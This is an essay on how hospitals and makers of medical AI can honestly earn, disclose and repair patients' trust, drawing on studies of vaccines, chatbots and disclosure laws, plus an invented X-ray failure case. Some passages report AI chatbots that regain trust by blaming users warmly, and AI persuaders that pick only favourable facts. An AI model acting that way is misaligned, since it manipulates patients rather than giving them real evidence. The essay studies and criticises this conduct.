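The hospital can truthfully call this software "95% accurate", since it is right about 9,497 people out of 10,000. A patient who reads that and then learns the software has flagged her may think she almost certainly has cancer, when her chance is about one in ten.

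The accuracy claim also fails the honesty test. Software that flagged nobody would be right about 9,940 of 10,000 people, so its maker could advertise 99.4% accuracy even though it would miss every cancer. Published figures for both cancers found and false alarms are much harder to exploit, because flagging nobody finds no cancers and flagging everybody raises 9,940 false alarms.

Another trick is to describe benefits and harms on different scales. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, call this "mismatched framing". If a new tool raises the number of cancers found from five to six per 1,000 people and adds one false alarm per 1,000, its maker could advertise "20% more cancers found" and "only one extra false alarm in 1,000". Both statements are true, but together they make the gain look larger than the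 harm, when each is one per 1,000 people.

Even the right figures are weak evidence if the operator or developer produced them alone. For example, researchers in Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported. Publishing one's own results is only a weakly honest way to raise trust until somebody else can check them.

### Explanations, friendliness and fame

Explaining how software works often raises trust, as Cadario and colleagues found with pictures of how an algorithm assesses a mole. But explanations also raise trust in bad tools. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making them better at telling its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

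An explanation of one particular result can do better. If the software marks the area that led it to flag a scan, a radiologist can check whether anything is wrong there. She would soon lose confidence in a tool that often marked healthy tissue. The explanation is honest here because someone competent can reject it, which most patients can't do themselves.

Certification has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certificates raised people's trust in an AI system before they had used it and made them less watchful. This is harmless if the certificate is hard to get, but otherwise patients become less careful without good reason.

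A chatbot's human-like manner is weak evidence of its competence. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a comparison of answers to 195 online health questions, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations. It also describes nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. An operator could exploit this by giving its chatbot a human name and letting patients assume they are talking to a person, though this would not make the software any safer.

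The test doesn't forbid kindness, even though a bad hospital can also train its staff to be polite. There are reasons to be kind other than raising trust. A frightened patient is better off with a gentle message than with a curt one, and a chatbot can acknowledge that she is worried without posing as a clinician who feels for her. The gentle tone becomes dishonest when the operator uses it in place of evidence that the advice is sound.

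Familiarity can be a good reason to trust a tool when people find out whether it was right. Someone who has used a translation app for a year has probably noticed its mistakes. A patient whose scans have gone through the same software for ten years has not, because a missed tumour may take years to be discovered and she may never learn that the software missed it. Zhou and colleagues cite research on teenagers who trusted a chatbot because it felt familiar, not because they judged it to be correct. In their own experiment, people who understood chatbots less trusted them more, unless they had read about the risks.

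The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. A celebrity normally knows nothing about a sepsis alert and loses little if it fails. Patients learn much more from a nurse who has used the alert for two years, is not paid by its maker and is free to say that it wastes her time. Her recommendation is informative because she would have complained about a bad alert.

### Persuasion by AI

Operators may soon rely less on celebrities, because AI has become very good at persuasion. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found that AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the experts chose their own issues, researched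 them in advance and stood to win £1,000, and also after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them. AI also raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

The AI's advantage over experts seems to come from supplying more information faster. Once coached, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. This matters for honesty because a patient can check one claim about a scan reader but not thirty in ten minutes. A chatbot could give her thirty true, favourable facts and leave out the one that would have changed her mind.

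These conversations weren't about medical AI, but a hospital could use the same method on patients who decline it. Whether that is honest depends on the chatbot's instructions. If the hospital tells it to get more patients to accept AI, it will find something encouraging to say about any tool. Researchers have already used AI to argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. If the hospital instead tells it to answer questions from a published audit, including the failures, a bad audit will lead to discouraging answers. The hospital could publish the instructions so that outsiders can tell which it has done. The chatbot can still honestly tailor its answers to each patient's worries, as a good nurse does.

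### Openness about drawbacks

The best evidence on how openness affects trust comes from vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, which they preregistered by recording their plan before collecting the data. Participants read either clear facts about a vaccine's good features, clear facts about its drawbacks, or vague reassurance that told them not to worry without giving facts to show why.

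Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, and it did not raise acceptance. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* says that vague messages lowered acceptance, but the paper's abstract says only that they didn't raise it.

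People in the experiment seem to have reasoned much like the patient at the hospital that won't publish its audit. Authorities can call any vaccine safe, so a message without facts is weak evidence of safety, and the missing facts give people a reason for doubt. Petersen told his university that the hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so authorities can still discuss the reasons with people. Hesitancy that comes from suspecting a cover-up is much harder to address.

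Later studies found that openness doesn't always reduce acceptance. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two British experiments with more than 4,000 adults, in which detailed information, including trial results, made no significant difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated.

Openness can raise trust, but it does not always do so. The Communication Initiative summarises two randomised trials, one of them with 2,928 British adults, that compared a persuasive vaccine message adapted from the NHS website with a balanced account of benefits, risks and uncertainties. People who started out negative or neutral about the vaccine found the balanced version more trustworthy. But when Wegwarth and colleagues asked 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans to rank four messages, 28% put the fully open one first, while 29% chose one that gave only the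 claim of 90% effectiveness and 19% chose a misleading one with mismatched scales.

The same survey suggests what those Germans had missed. About a third said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, and most of this group thought information had been missing. Among everyone who thought information had been missing, the most common complaint was the lack of detailed figures on side effects. People's memories of the pandemic may have affected these answers, and a survey can't show that missing figures caused the scepticism.

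Admitting uncertainty has its clearest benefit when later news is bad. Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 people about a hypothetical vaccine and gave some of them a margin of uncertainty for its safety and effectiveness. Stating the margin did little harm at first. When the results then turned out worse than expected but within the margin, people who had seen it lost less confidence. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a similar British trial by Batteux and colleagues, in which trust in a government representative fell less if the first message had admitted uncertainty.

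According to Gretton and Mastroianni, saying "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" can cause more distrust than giving a range of numbers, and people tend to receive narrow ranges better than wide ones. An operator that has tested its software on very few patients can honestly give only a wide range, and would have to test more patients before reporting a narrower one.

Openness can also mislead if it exaggerates doubt. A University of Copenhagen (2026) study found that people who read a vaccine text stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree trusted the health authority less and were more likely to accept conspiracy theories. A hospital using the scan reader from the Swedish MASAI trial would mislead women if it told them experts don't know whether AI-supported screening is safe. It should state how much uncertainty remains, which is fairly little after that trial.

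### How far the vaccine result carries over

The finding that vague reassurance does little good is the most likely to carry over to medical AI, because it rests on a general point about evidence. The rise in trust is less certain to carry over, because Petersen and colleagues measured trust in health authorities, and a public hospital resembles a health authority more than an insurer or a software company does. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment on an acne medicine in which a local clinician could give a fairly narrow range for the risk of side effects without losing credibility, but a drug company could not.

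Patients also have less choice about AI than about vaccines. People can refuse a vaccine after reading about its drawbacks. Someone who reads about the drawbacks of a sepsis alert that runs on every patient is left worried but unable to refuse it, and she may trust the hospital less for telling her. Many hospitals also have no figures to disclose, because nobody has tested the software on their own patients.

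Zhou and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for AI, with 500 people. The comparison group saw only a general disclaimer like "AI can make mistakes." The others read a series of cards about specific chatbot risks, and some groups' cards focused on health or explained why the risks arise. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

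The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by a moderate amount (a Cohen's d of 0.45). Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. The people who knew least had trusted chatbots most, and the cards affected them most, so some of this fall was probably a correction of excessive trust.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but overall the cards did not. Confidence was higher only among people who had done better on a two-question test of AI knowledge, and it was lower among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. So a warning can make people wary without teaching them which answers to doubt. The experiment didn't test whether people accepted good answers and rejected bad ones, or whether they trusted whoever had warned them, so it can't show whether openness about AI earns the kind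 of trust that Petersen and colleagues found.

### Telling patients that AI was involved

Most Americans want their provider to tell them when AI is used in their care, yet in experiments people often respond badly when they are told, which makes disclosure awkward for an honest operator. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested the effect in many kinds of work, including managers' and professors'. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, those who disclosed using AI were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona that people lose even more trust if their AI use comes out later.

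A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss to three doubts: whether using AI is a normal way to do the job, whether the person made a real effort, and whether the work is really theirs. A patient who gets an AI-drafted message could well doubt the effort, since she may have written because she wanted her doctor's attention. Disclosure also hurt the doctors in the 2026 advertisements tested by Reis and colleagues. People would not travel as far, pay as much or wait as long to see a doctor who said he used AI as one who said he never did.

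Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, sent 2,511 members of a patient panel at Duke University Health System invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, and 1,455 responded. Either a doctor or ChatGPT had written the reply to the patient in each exchange. The reply was labelled as written by a doctor, labelled as written by AI, or not labelled, and some of the labels were false.

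People preferred the AI's replies, which were longer and more detailed, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a doctor label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effects of the reply and the label depended on each other, so they can be added up. An AI draft with an honest label would score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's own reply with no label. Most of the panel were well educated, all had volunteered to advise the hospital, and none were waiting for a real answer, but on this evidence disclosing the use of AI lowers satisfaction only slightly.

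How much an operator discloses also affects trust, though the best evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted news articles with a one-line notice about AI as much as articles with none, while a detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles. Saying nothing can also reduce trust once people expect AI everywhere. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers of research abstracts without a notice speculated about whether AI had written them. A notice ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy.

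Patients also care about what the AI did. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked Germans to imagine eye examinations in which software helped the doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features of the image and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. A second experiment, with 570 people, repeated this result, but the suggested diagnosis did not lower trust when the doctor examined the images alone before looking at the software's output. Participants had worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor.

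A hospital could respond by having doctors judge each image before they see the software's result, which may also keep the software from swaying them. Or it could merely claim that they do, and the experiment suggests that the claim alone would raise trust. The claim passes the honesty test only if a patient or inspector could check it, for example from records of when the doctor opened the image and when the software's result appeared.

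### For and against disclosure

Patients disagree about whether they want to be told when AI is used. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whom he wouldn't ask about tools. Another wanted to know because the software might have influenced his doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison works better for a tool the doctor controls than for one that can change the doctor's mind, or that wrote the words the patient takes to be the doctor's.

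The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, makes a stronger objection to telling patients that AI was used. A bare notice means little to them, while a full account of the software's risks and workings may overwhelm them. Doctors use many other aids without announcing them, and a notice about AI could put patients off good advice. If the notice lowers trust equally for good and bad software, it doesn't help patients tell the two apart.

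However, the label corrects a mistake. Satisfaction in the Duke study was about the same with a doctor's name as with no label, probably because people assume that a person wrote an unlabeled message. A hospital that says nothing benefits from that assumption, and would benefit just as much if its doctors sent the drafts unread, so silence fails the honesty test. Cavalier and colleagues add that patients have a right to know where their information comes from, and that hiding it would widen the gap in power between them and their clinicians. A patient who knows that software drafted a message may also question an odd dose instead of assuming that her doctor meant it.

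The wording of the label can undo this. When Duke's patients ranked five versions, a third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording would be misleading if the software had written the whole draft and Dr. T. had barely changed it. UC San Diego Health tells patients that part of the message was generated automatically and that a named doctor reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. That label is more informative, as long as the doctor does review and edit the drafts.

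Voluntary disclosure puts honest operators at a disadvantage. In the 2025 experiment by Reis and colleagues, doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI competed with doctors whose advertisements did not, but who may have used it just as much. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of not disclosing.

### What the law requires

Several American states have created such a duty. California's AB 3030, signed in September 2024, covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about clinical matters. The law requires a disclaimer that AI generated the message, along with instructions for reaching a human. According to *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024), the disclaimer may have to appear before, during or at the end of the communication. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and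 reviewed, so it wouldn't cover most AI drafts that doctors check before sending.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, goes further and requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. The notice must be conspicuous, in plain language and free of "dark patterns" (designs that trick people into overlooking or accepting something), but it may be a link to a web page. Doctors who break the law can lose their licences or face fines, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

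More states are following. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 29 new laws on AI in health care in 20 states in 2026, out of more than 280 bills. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that some laws require patients' informed consent as well as disclosure, and gives Maine and Arizona as examples of states with new rules for providers.

The California and Texas laws require disclosure of whether AI was used, but not of how well it works. A hospital with an excellent scan reader and a hospital with a poor one could meet the Texas requirement with the same sentence on a web page. The laws usefully end a deception, but they don't give patients a reason to trust one tool over another.

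### A notice that would pass the test

An honest operator can add that reason itself. The notice for the invented screening software, with more invented details about how the hospital uses it, might read as follows.

> We use software to help read your scan. A doctor reads it first, then looks at what the software marked and decides whether to call you back. A university tested the software on 10,000 people screened at this hospital, 60 of whom had cancer. The software flagged 54 of them and missed 6. It also flagged 497 people who did not have cancer. If the software flags your scan, your chance of having cancer is about 1 in 10. If it doesn't, your chance is about 1 in 1,600, so please see a doctor if you notice any symptoms. These figures are uncertain because so few people in the test had cancer. Over many years the software might find anywhere from 48 to 57 of every 60 cancers. Only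 500 people in the test were Black, and 3 of them had cancer, which is too few to tell us whether the software works equally well for Black patients. The software takes the place of a second doctor. In the same test, second doctors found 53 of the 60 cancers and wrongly flagged 470 people, which is too close for us to say which is better. We use the software because we don't have enough doctors to read every scan twice. We pay the maker a fixed yearly fee, whatever the software finds. The maker did not pay for the test and does not keep your scan. You can read the full results at the front desk. You can also ask there to have two doctors read your scan instead, though your result may take a week longer.

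A hospital with worse software could not truthfully print this notice. If its software found only 30 of the 60 cancers, or if it paid the maker for each patient the software turned away, the hospital would have to disclose that or omit it, and readers used to such notices would see that something was missing. The notice also leaves out claims any hospital could make, such as that its software is state of the art. A hospital could still lie about the figures, so the notice names an outside tester.

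The notice's main weakness is its length. Blumenthal-Barby's worry about overwhelming patients applies here, and many people will read only the first few lines. The hospital could put the opening paragraph and the right to two doctors on the appointment letter, and give the rest to anyone who asks or follows a link. Cavalier and colleagues think letting each patient choose how much to hear about AI is reasonable in principle but hard to run. Offering a short notice and a long one comes close to that and is much easier.

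As the vaccine experiments suggest, some patients who read that nine in ten flagged people don't have cancer will ask for the two doctors instead. In the invented test, those doctors did about as well as the software, so the main drawback for these patients is a week's wait.

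## Repairing trust after a failure

A hospital that is honest about its software will sometimes have to tell a patient that the software failed in her care. Trust repair means any rise in trust after a failure has lowered it, and complete repair returns trust to its earlier level. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, take these definitions from earlier research and describe three routes to repair.

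An operator can change how people explain the failure, for example by accepting the blame or by showing that something else was the cause. It can mend the relationship by apologising, showing concern or paying compensation. Or it can change the structure that allowed the failure, for example by having a second doctor recheck every scan. An apology or a good explanation can raise trust even if the tool is unchanged, but a change in structure can make another failure less likely, which gives patients a reason to trust the operator again.

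### Whether trust is easier to lose than to regain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risks such as nuclear power stem more from distrust than from public ignorance. He also argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which researchers call the asymmetry principle. *Vulnerability or resilience?* describes the research behind this principle, in which people rated how different news events at a nuclear plant in their community would affect their trust. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

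The principle has held up fairly well, but what people already believe matters too. In two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that both the kind of news and people's existing trust had an effect. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* describes research in which people gave more weight to information that fitted their beliefs. A patient who has trusted her hospital for years may therefore see a missed tumour as an exception, while one whose family has been treated badly may see it as confirming her distrust.

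A sensible patient would show some of the asymmetry. Suppose again that half of all scan readers are right 95% of the time and the other half 75%. The worse readers are five times as likely to misread a given scan (25% against 5%), but the better readers are only 1.27 times as likely to read it correctly. After seeing one mistake, a patient would need to see about seven correct readings to regain her earlier confidence. She is unlikely to see them, because nobody tells her when an all-clear proves right.

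People can also go back to using a tool without trusting it again. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI that made errors for a while and then stopped making them. Their joint performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, but the trust they reported did not. A hospital can't assume that staff trust a tool again just because they have resumed using it after a failure.

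A good explanation can help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to help. It told half only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone out of the building first. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end it had returned to 7.9 among people told about the rescue, but only to 6.2 among the others. However, the robot was truthfully explaining a justified refusal, whereas a hospital usually has to explain an error.

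Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of advice. One error sharply reduced their trust. Explanations afterwards restored it, and there were signs that it rose above its starting level. If people trust a tool more after an error than before, the explanation should have taught them something new about its quality. Otherwise the operator has persuaded them without giving them a good reason for the added trust.

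### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

How an operator can repair trust depends on whether people think it lacked skill or acted dishonestly. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. In one version, the recruiter had heard that she once filed a client's tax return incorrectly because she did not know the tax rules, and in another, that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, admitting responsibility and expressing regret, or denied the accusation.

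Apologizing generally restored more trust than denial when people were accused of ignorance, but denial restored more when they were accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so one bad performance is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the person will do better. But people believe that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to cheating once convinces them that the person is dishonest. Later honest behaviour does little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

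People may be less willing to excuse an error by software than one by a competent person. Han and Ko describe research suggesting that many people expect machines to perform perfectly, and so treat one error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate.

In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, 444 students read an official ruling, after the interview, on whether the accountant was guilty. Overall, a guilty accountant kept more trust if she had apologised than if she had denied the offence. But when the offence was deliberate, having lied about it barely reduced trust in her on most measures. *Denial outperforms apology*, by Fuoli et al., contrasts such results with the usual advice that companies in a crisis should apologise. An insurer that cared only about its reputation might conclude that it should deny everything. However, the students had lost nothing themselves, and patients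 who had been refused care might be less forgiving of a lie.

Financial compensation affects trust much as an apology does. In *Is Trust for Sale?*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) asked Americans to judge someone who had cost another person $100 through either lack of skill or dishonesty. They also had Belgian students watch one player cost a partner money, then choose which of the two to work with. Compensation restored trust after failures of competence but not after failures of integrity. Paying more than the loss did not restore more trust in either case.

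A misread scan is normally a failure of competence. The hospital wanted to find the tumour, and better software or a second reader would help. An insurer that hides an algorithm built to refuse care it owes has failed in integrity. The algorithm may be working as the insurer intended, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem.

The same software can be involved in a failure of competence or of integrity, depending on what people knew. If a hospital learns that its scan reader misses tumours in dense breast tissue and keeps using it without telling anyone, the next missed tumour is also a failure of integrity. If an insurer's software refuses claims because of a coding error that nobody has noticed, it is a failure of competence until someone notices the error and does nothing. Operators therefore gain by calling a deliberate choice a "glitch". In Kim and colleagues' experiments,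 the wrong tax return was the same in every version, and only the explanation differed. Outsiders need records of who knew what, and when, to tell which explanation is true.

After a failure of integrity, structural change is the most promising way to repair trust, because it makes patients less dependent on the operator's character. The insurer could reopen the refusals, pay what it owed, and let outsiders check its decisions. Few experiments test such changes, so the argument for them is stronger than the direct evidence.

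### Betrayal by a health institution

Institutional betrayal happens when an organisation wrongs or fails to protect someone who depends on it. A clinic can do this just by dismissing a patient's symptoms and making it hard to complain. Richie, Langhinrichsen-Rohling and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, tested ways of repairing the damage. They analysed answers from 191 American university students, who imagined seeing a doctor about headaches or stomach pain and being treated this way.

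Each student then read one of four endings, in which the doctor apologised, an administrator apologised, a representative said the student's experience had led the organisation to change, or nobody tried to repair the relationship. Students rated their trust in the health care team before and after the ending, and then rated how much the ending had repaired the relationship.

| Ending | Share of the change in trust scores accounted for | Perceived repair (6 to 30) |
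|---|---|---|
| Organisational change | 33% | 20.4 |
| Doctor's apology | 26% | 19.0 |
| Administrator's apology | 4% | 16.3 |
| No repair | 2% | 9.9 |

The percentages are shares of statistical variation, so 33% doesn't mean that trust rose by a third. Richie and colleagues had expected organisational change to work best, but it did not differ significantly from the doctor's apology. Organisational change did more than the apology to reduce students' expectations of bad treatment in future. Only the doctor's apology left students significantly less inclined to avoid health care than those who got no repair, and that effect was small.

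None of the scenarios involved AI, and students imagining a bad appointment have less at stake than patients who have been harmed. The students also only read that the organisation was changing, which any hospital can claim. The result therefore shows how a promise affects trust before anyone knows whether the hospital has kept it.

### An AI doctor that was wrong about fish oil

Chen and colleagues studied a failure by AI itself. They recruited 512 people in China, three-quarters of whom had used AI doctors more than ten times. Participants read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave advice about fish oil that conflicted with what they knew, and their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7.

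The AI doctor then tried to regain users' trust. It either took the blame for finding inaccurate information or blamed the user for giving it too little. It offered either sympathy or facts about doses, and it appeared either with a human-like figure or in a plain chat window. Average trust rose to 3.88, making up about a third of the loss. Every participant got some kind of recovery message, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

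Taking the blame, showing sympathy and having a human-like figure each restored only 0.2 to 0.3 points more trust than the alternative, and each explained less than 2% of the variation in trust. Combinations of these factors had larger effects.

| What the AI doctor did | Trust with a plain chat window | Trust with a human-like figure |
|---|---|---|
| Took the blame and gave facts | 4.11 | 3.89 |
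| Took the blame and gave sympathy | 3.82 | 4.13 |
| Blamed the user and gave facts | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| Blamed the user and gave sympathy | 3.61 | 4.38 |

The AI doctor that scored highest had a human-like figure and blamed the user kindly. Each group had only about 64 people, too few to tell the top scores apart reliably, but the human-like figure clearly removed the advantage the AI doctor gained by taking the blame itself.

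Participants gave the warmer and more human-like versions of the AI doctor higher scores on a scale that included competence and reliability, although warmth and appearance did not make it more reliable. The trust they regained wasn't based on evidence, and a worse chatbot could have won it the same way, so these methods fail the honesty test. Taking the blame is more honest if the account is true, but it doesn't show that anyone has corrected the fault.

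Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors don't always need to accept full responsibility, and can offer sympathy when the user left something out. That is fair if the user did leave something out, although a good chatbot would have asked about it. An operator that chose whichever explanation restored the most trust would be deceiving its patients.

### Who can apologise for software

Studies of apologies by machines have had mixed results. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early study in which a robot regained its likeability after an error but little of its perceived intelligence. Webb and colleagues cite a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations by robots, which found that none consistently worked best. They also cite an experiment in which robots failed repeatedly and none of these responses fully restored trust.

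Harland and colleagues list 12 components of an apology, using the example of a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone. He can say sorry, accept the blame, explain what happened and express regret. He can also offer to replace the book and promise to keep his phone away, and then do both. A chatbot can produce all the words but usually can't follow through, because it has no money to pay compensation and no power to order more testing or change supplier.

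Harland and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology can still comfort people and tell them about the system's limits. It is useful for a chatbot to say at once that the dose it gave was wrong and what the right dose is. But the operator may then treat the matter as closed, even though nobody who could prevent a repeat has accepted responsibility.

Only the people who made the decisions can apologise for them. A doctor can apologise for relying on a wrong result, the hospital's leaders for buying the software and failing to test it, and the developer for the defect. Richie and colleagues' results suggest that patients respond better to their doctor than to an administrator. But a hospital could exploit this by sending doctors to apologise for software they didn't choose, which would protect the managers who did. It would be more honest for the doctor to apologise for her own part and for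 someone with authority over the software to explain what will change.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals have more experience of repairing trust after human errors. According to Medical Economics (2026), most followed a policy of "deny and defend" for decades because they feared that admitting mistakes would bring lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system switched to full disclosure in 2001, and many others have since set up similar schemes, known as communication and resolution programmes.

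*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) describes communication and resolution programmes, in which the hospital identifies harm early, talks openly with the patient and family, investigates the causes, supports everyone involved, and offers compensation or other redress without waiting for a lawsuit. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a patient who suffers a bad outcome despite reasonable care should still get an honest explanation, but not compensation.

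Benjamin and Gallagher report that hospitals adopted the approach without the feared dramatic rise in claims and costs, and in some cases with significant improvements. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviewed five studies of such programmes, and most found fewer claims and lower costs.

There is less evidence about patients' trust. *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* describes a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans, in which 98.8% wanted to hear about an error as soon as staff discovered it. A 2018 survey covered 253 Massachusetts residents who had experienced a medical error. Three to six years after the error, 67% reported a loss of trust and 57% avoided the clinicians or organisations involved, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Open communication limits medical errors adverse effects,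 study finds*.

*Open communication about medical errors is linked to decreased emotional harm* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2020) describes a survey in which people whose clinicians had been open about the error were less likely to feel sad or avoid care. This is only indirect evidence that openness restores trust. The survey also can't show that openness caused the difference, since open hospitals may treat harmed patients better in other ways.

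Adoption remains uneven. The agency that runs Medicare now requires US hospitals to state whether they have such a programme, and Britain and Australia have legal duties of candour. Benjamin and Gallagher warn that legal duties can lead hospitals to do only the minimum.

Medical AI makes trust harder to repair because one fault can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices. The closest precedent is a policy of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The policy required disclosure of large-scale harm, according to *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*. A hospital that finds a fault in its software similarly has to look for everyone the fault may have harmed, including people who haven't complained.

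### One failure, from discovery to correction

An invented case shows how a hospital could repair trust after a failure. One doctor reads each chest X-ray, with software as the second reader. In June, a radiologist finds a tumour on a new X-ray of a patient called Ruth. The tumour was also visible on her March X-ray, which both the doctor who read it and the software had cleared.

The radiologist reports this the same day. The medical director, who has the power to suspend the software, does so, and a second doctor starts reading every X-ray again. These steps come before any apology because other patients are at risk that afternoon.

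The next day Ruth's doctor and the doctor who misread the X-ray tell her in person. The second doctor says, "I should have seen the tumour in March, and I'm sorry. The software that checks our work missed it too. We don't know why yet, and we have stopped using it." They discuss her treatment and introduce a staff member who will ring her every Friday, even when there is no news. They also encourage her to have a lawyer, as a checklist from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, recommends.

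Within a week, the medical director writes to all 12,000 people whose X-rays the software has read since February. The letter explains that the software missed a tumour, that a doctor is rereading their X-rays, and that they will hear the result by the end of July whatever it is. It also asks anyone with symptoms to see a doctor. The hospital writes before the results are in because someone with a persistent cough may be ignoring it after a false all-clear, even though the letter will worry thousands of people who are well.

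In the third week the developer suggests that Ruth moved and blurred the image. The hospital tells her this is the developer's theory, which the hospital hasn't confirmed. Ruth replies that nobody mentioned any movement, and that the technician had told her the X-ray machine was new. Hickson and colleagues describe a similar invented case, in which a hospital blames a miscount for a sponge left inside a patient. A remark by the patient then leads the hospital to discover that a bullying surgeon had disrupted the count.

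The hospital therefore sorts the results by machine. Of the 20 missed tumours the doctors find, 12 were among the 2,400 X-rays from the new machine and eight were among the 9,600 from older machines. The new machine's rate of one in 200 was six times the older machines' rate of one in 1,200. The hospital also finds that it had not tested the software on the new machine, although the developer had told it to do so for any new machine.

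In the sixth week the medical director meets Ruth, and then each of the other 19 patients. She says, "We were told to test the software on the new machine and we didn't. That was our mistake, and it delayed your treatment." She offers compensation for the delay and gives Ruth the findings in writing, so that Ruth can check them with anyone she likes and hold the hospital to them. *Verbal or Written?* (Gao and Yan, 2022) found that spoken apologies repaired trust better after failures of competence and written ones after failures of integrity, so it makes sense to do both when patients may suspect either kind of failure.

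If the records showed that managers had known about the missed tumours since April, the medical director would have to say so. The failure would then be one of integrity, and an apology with compensation would probably not be enough to repair trust. An outside body would have to take over the investigation, and the managers would have to lose control of the software.

In October the developer supplies a corrected version. The hospital asks a university to test it on 100 X-rays from the new machine that are known to show tumours. Before the test, the hospital publishes a pass mark of 85, the number second doctors usually find. The old version finds 41 and the corrected one 90. With only 100 X-rays, the corrected version's true detection rate could be from about 83% to 94%, so the hospital keeps a second doctor reading X-rays from that machine for another six months and records what each reader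 finds.

The following spring the medical director writes to all 12,000 people again. Of the 108 tumours found on the new machine's X-rays in those six months, the software flagged 97 and the second doctors 92. The hospital will use the software as its second reader again, and anyone can still ask for two doctors. If the software had flagged 60, the director would have told them that the hospital was giving it up.

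Ruth may still ask for two doctors, and the hospital shouldn't count that as a failure. Before March she trusted it to test its software on its own machines, and it hadn't done so. Fully restoring her trust would mean returning to a level the hospital didn't deserve at the time. She now has better evidence about the software, and a reason to ask whether the hospital has tested the next machine.

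## What oversight would have to show

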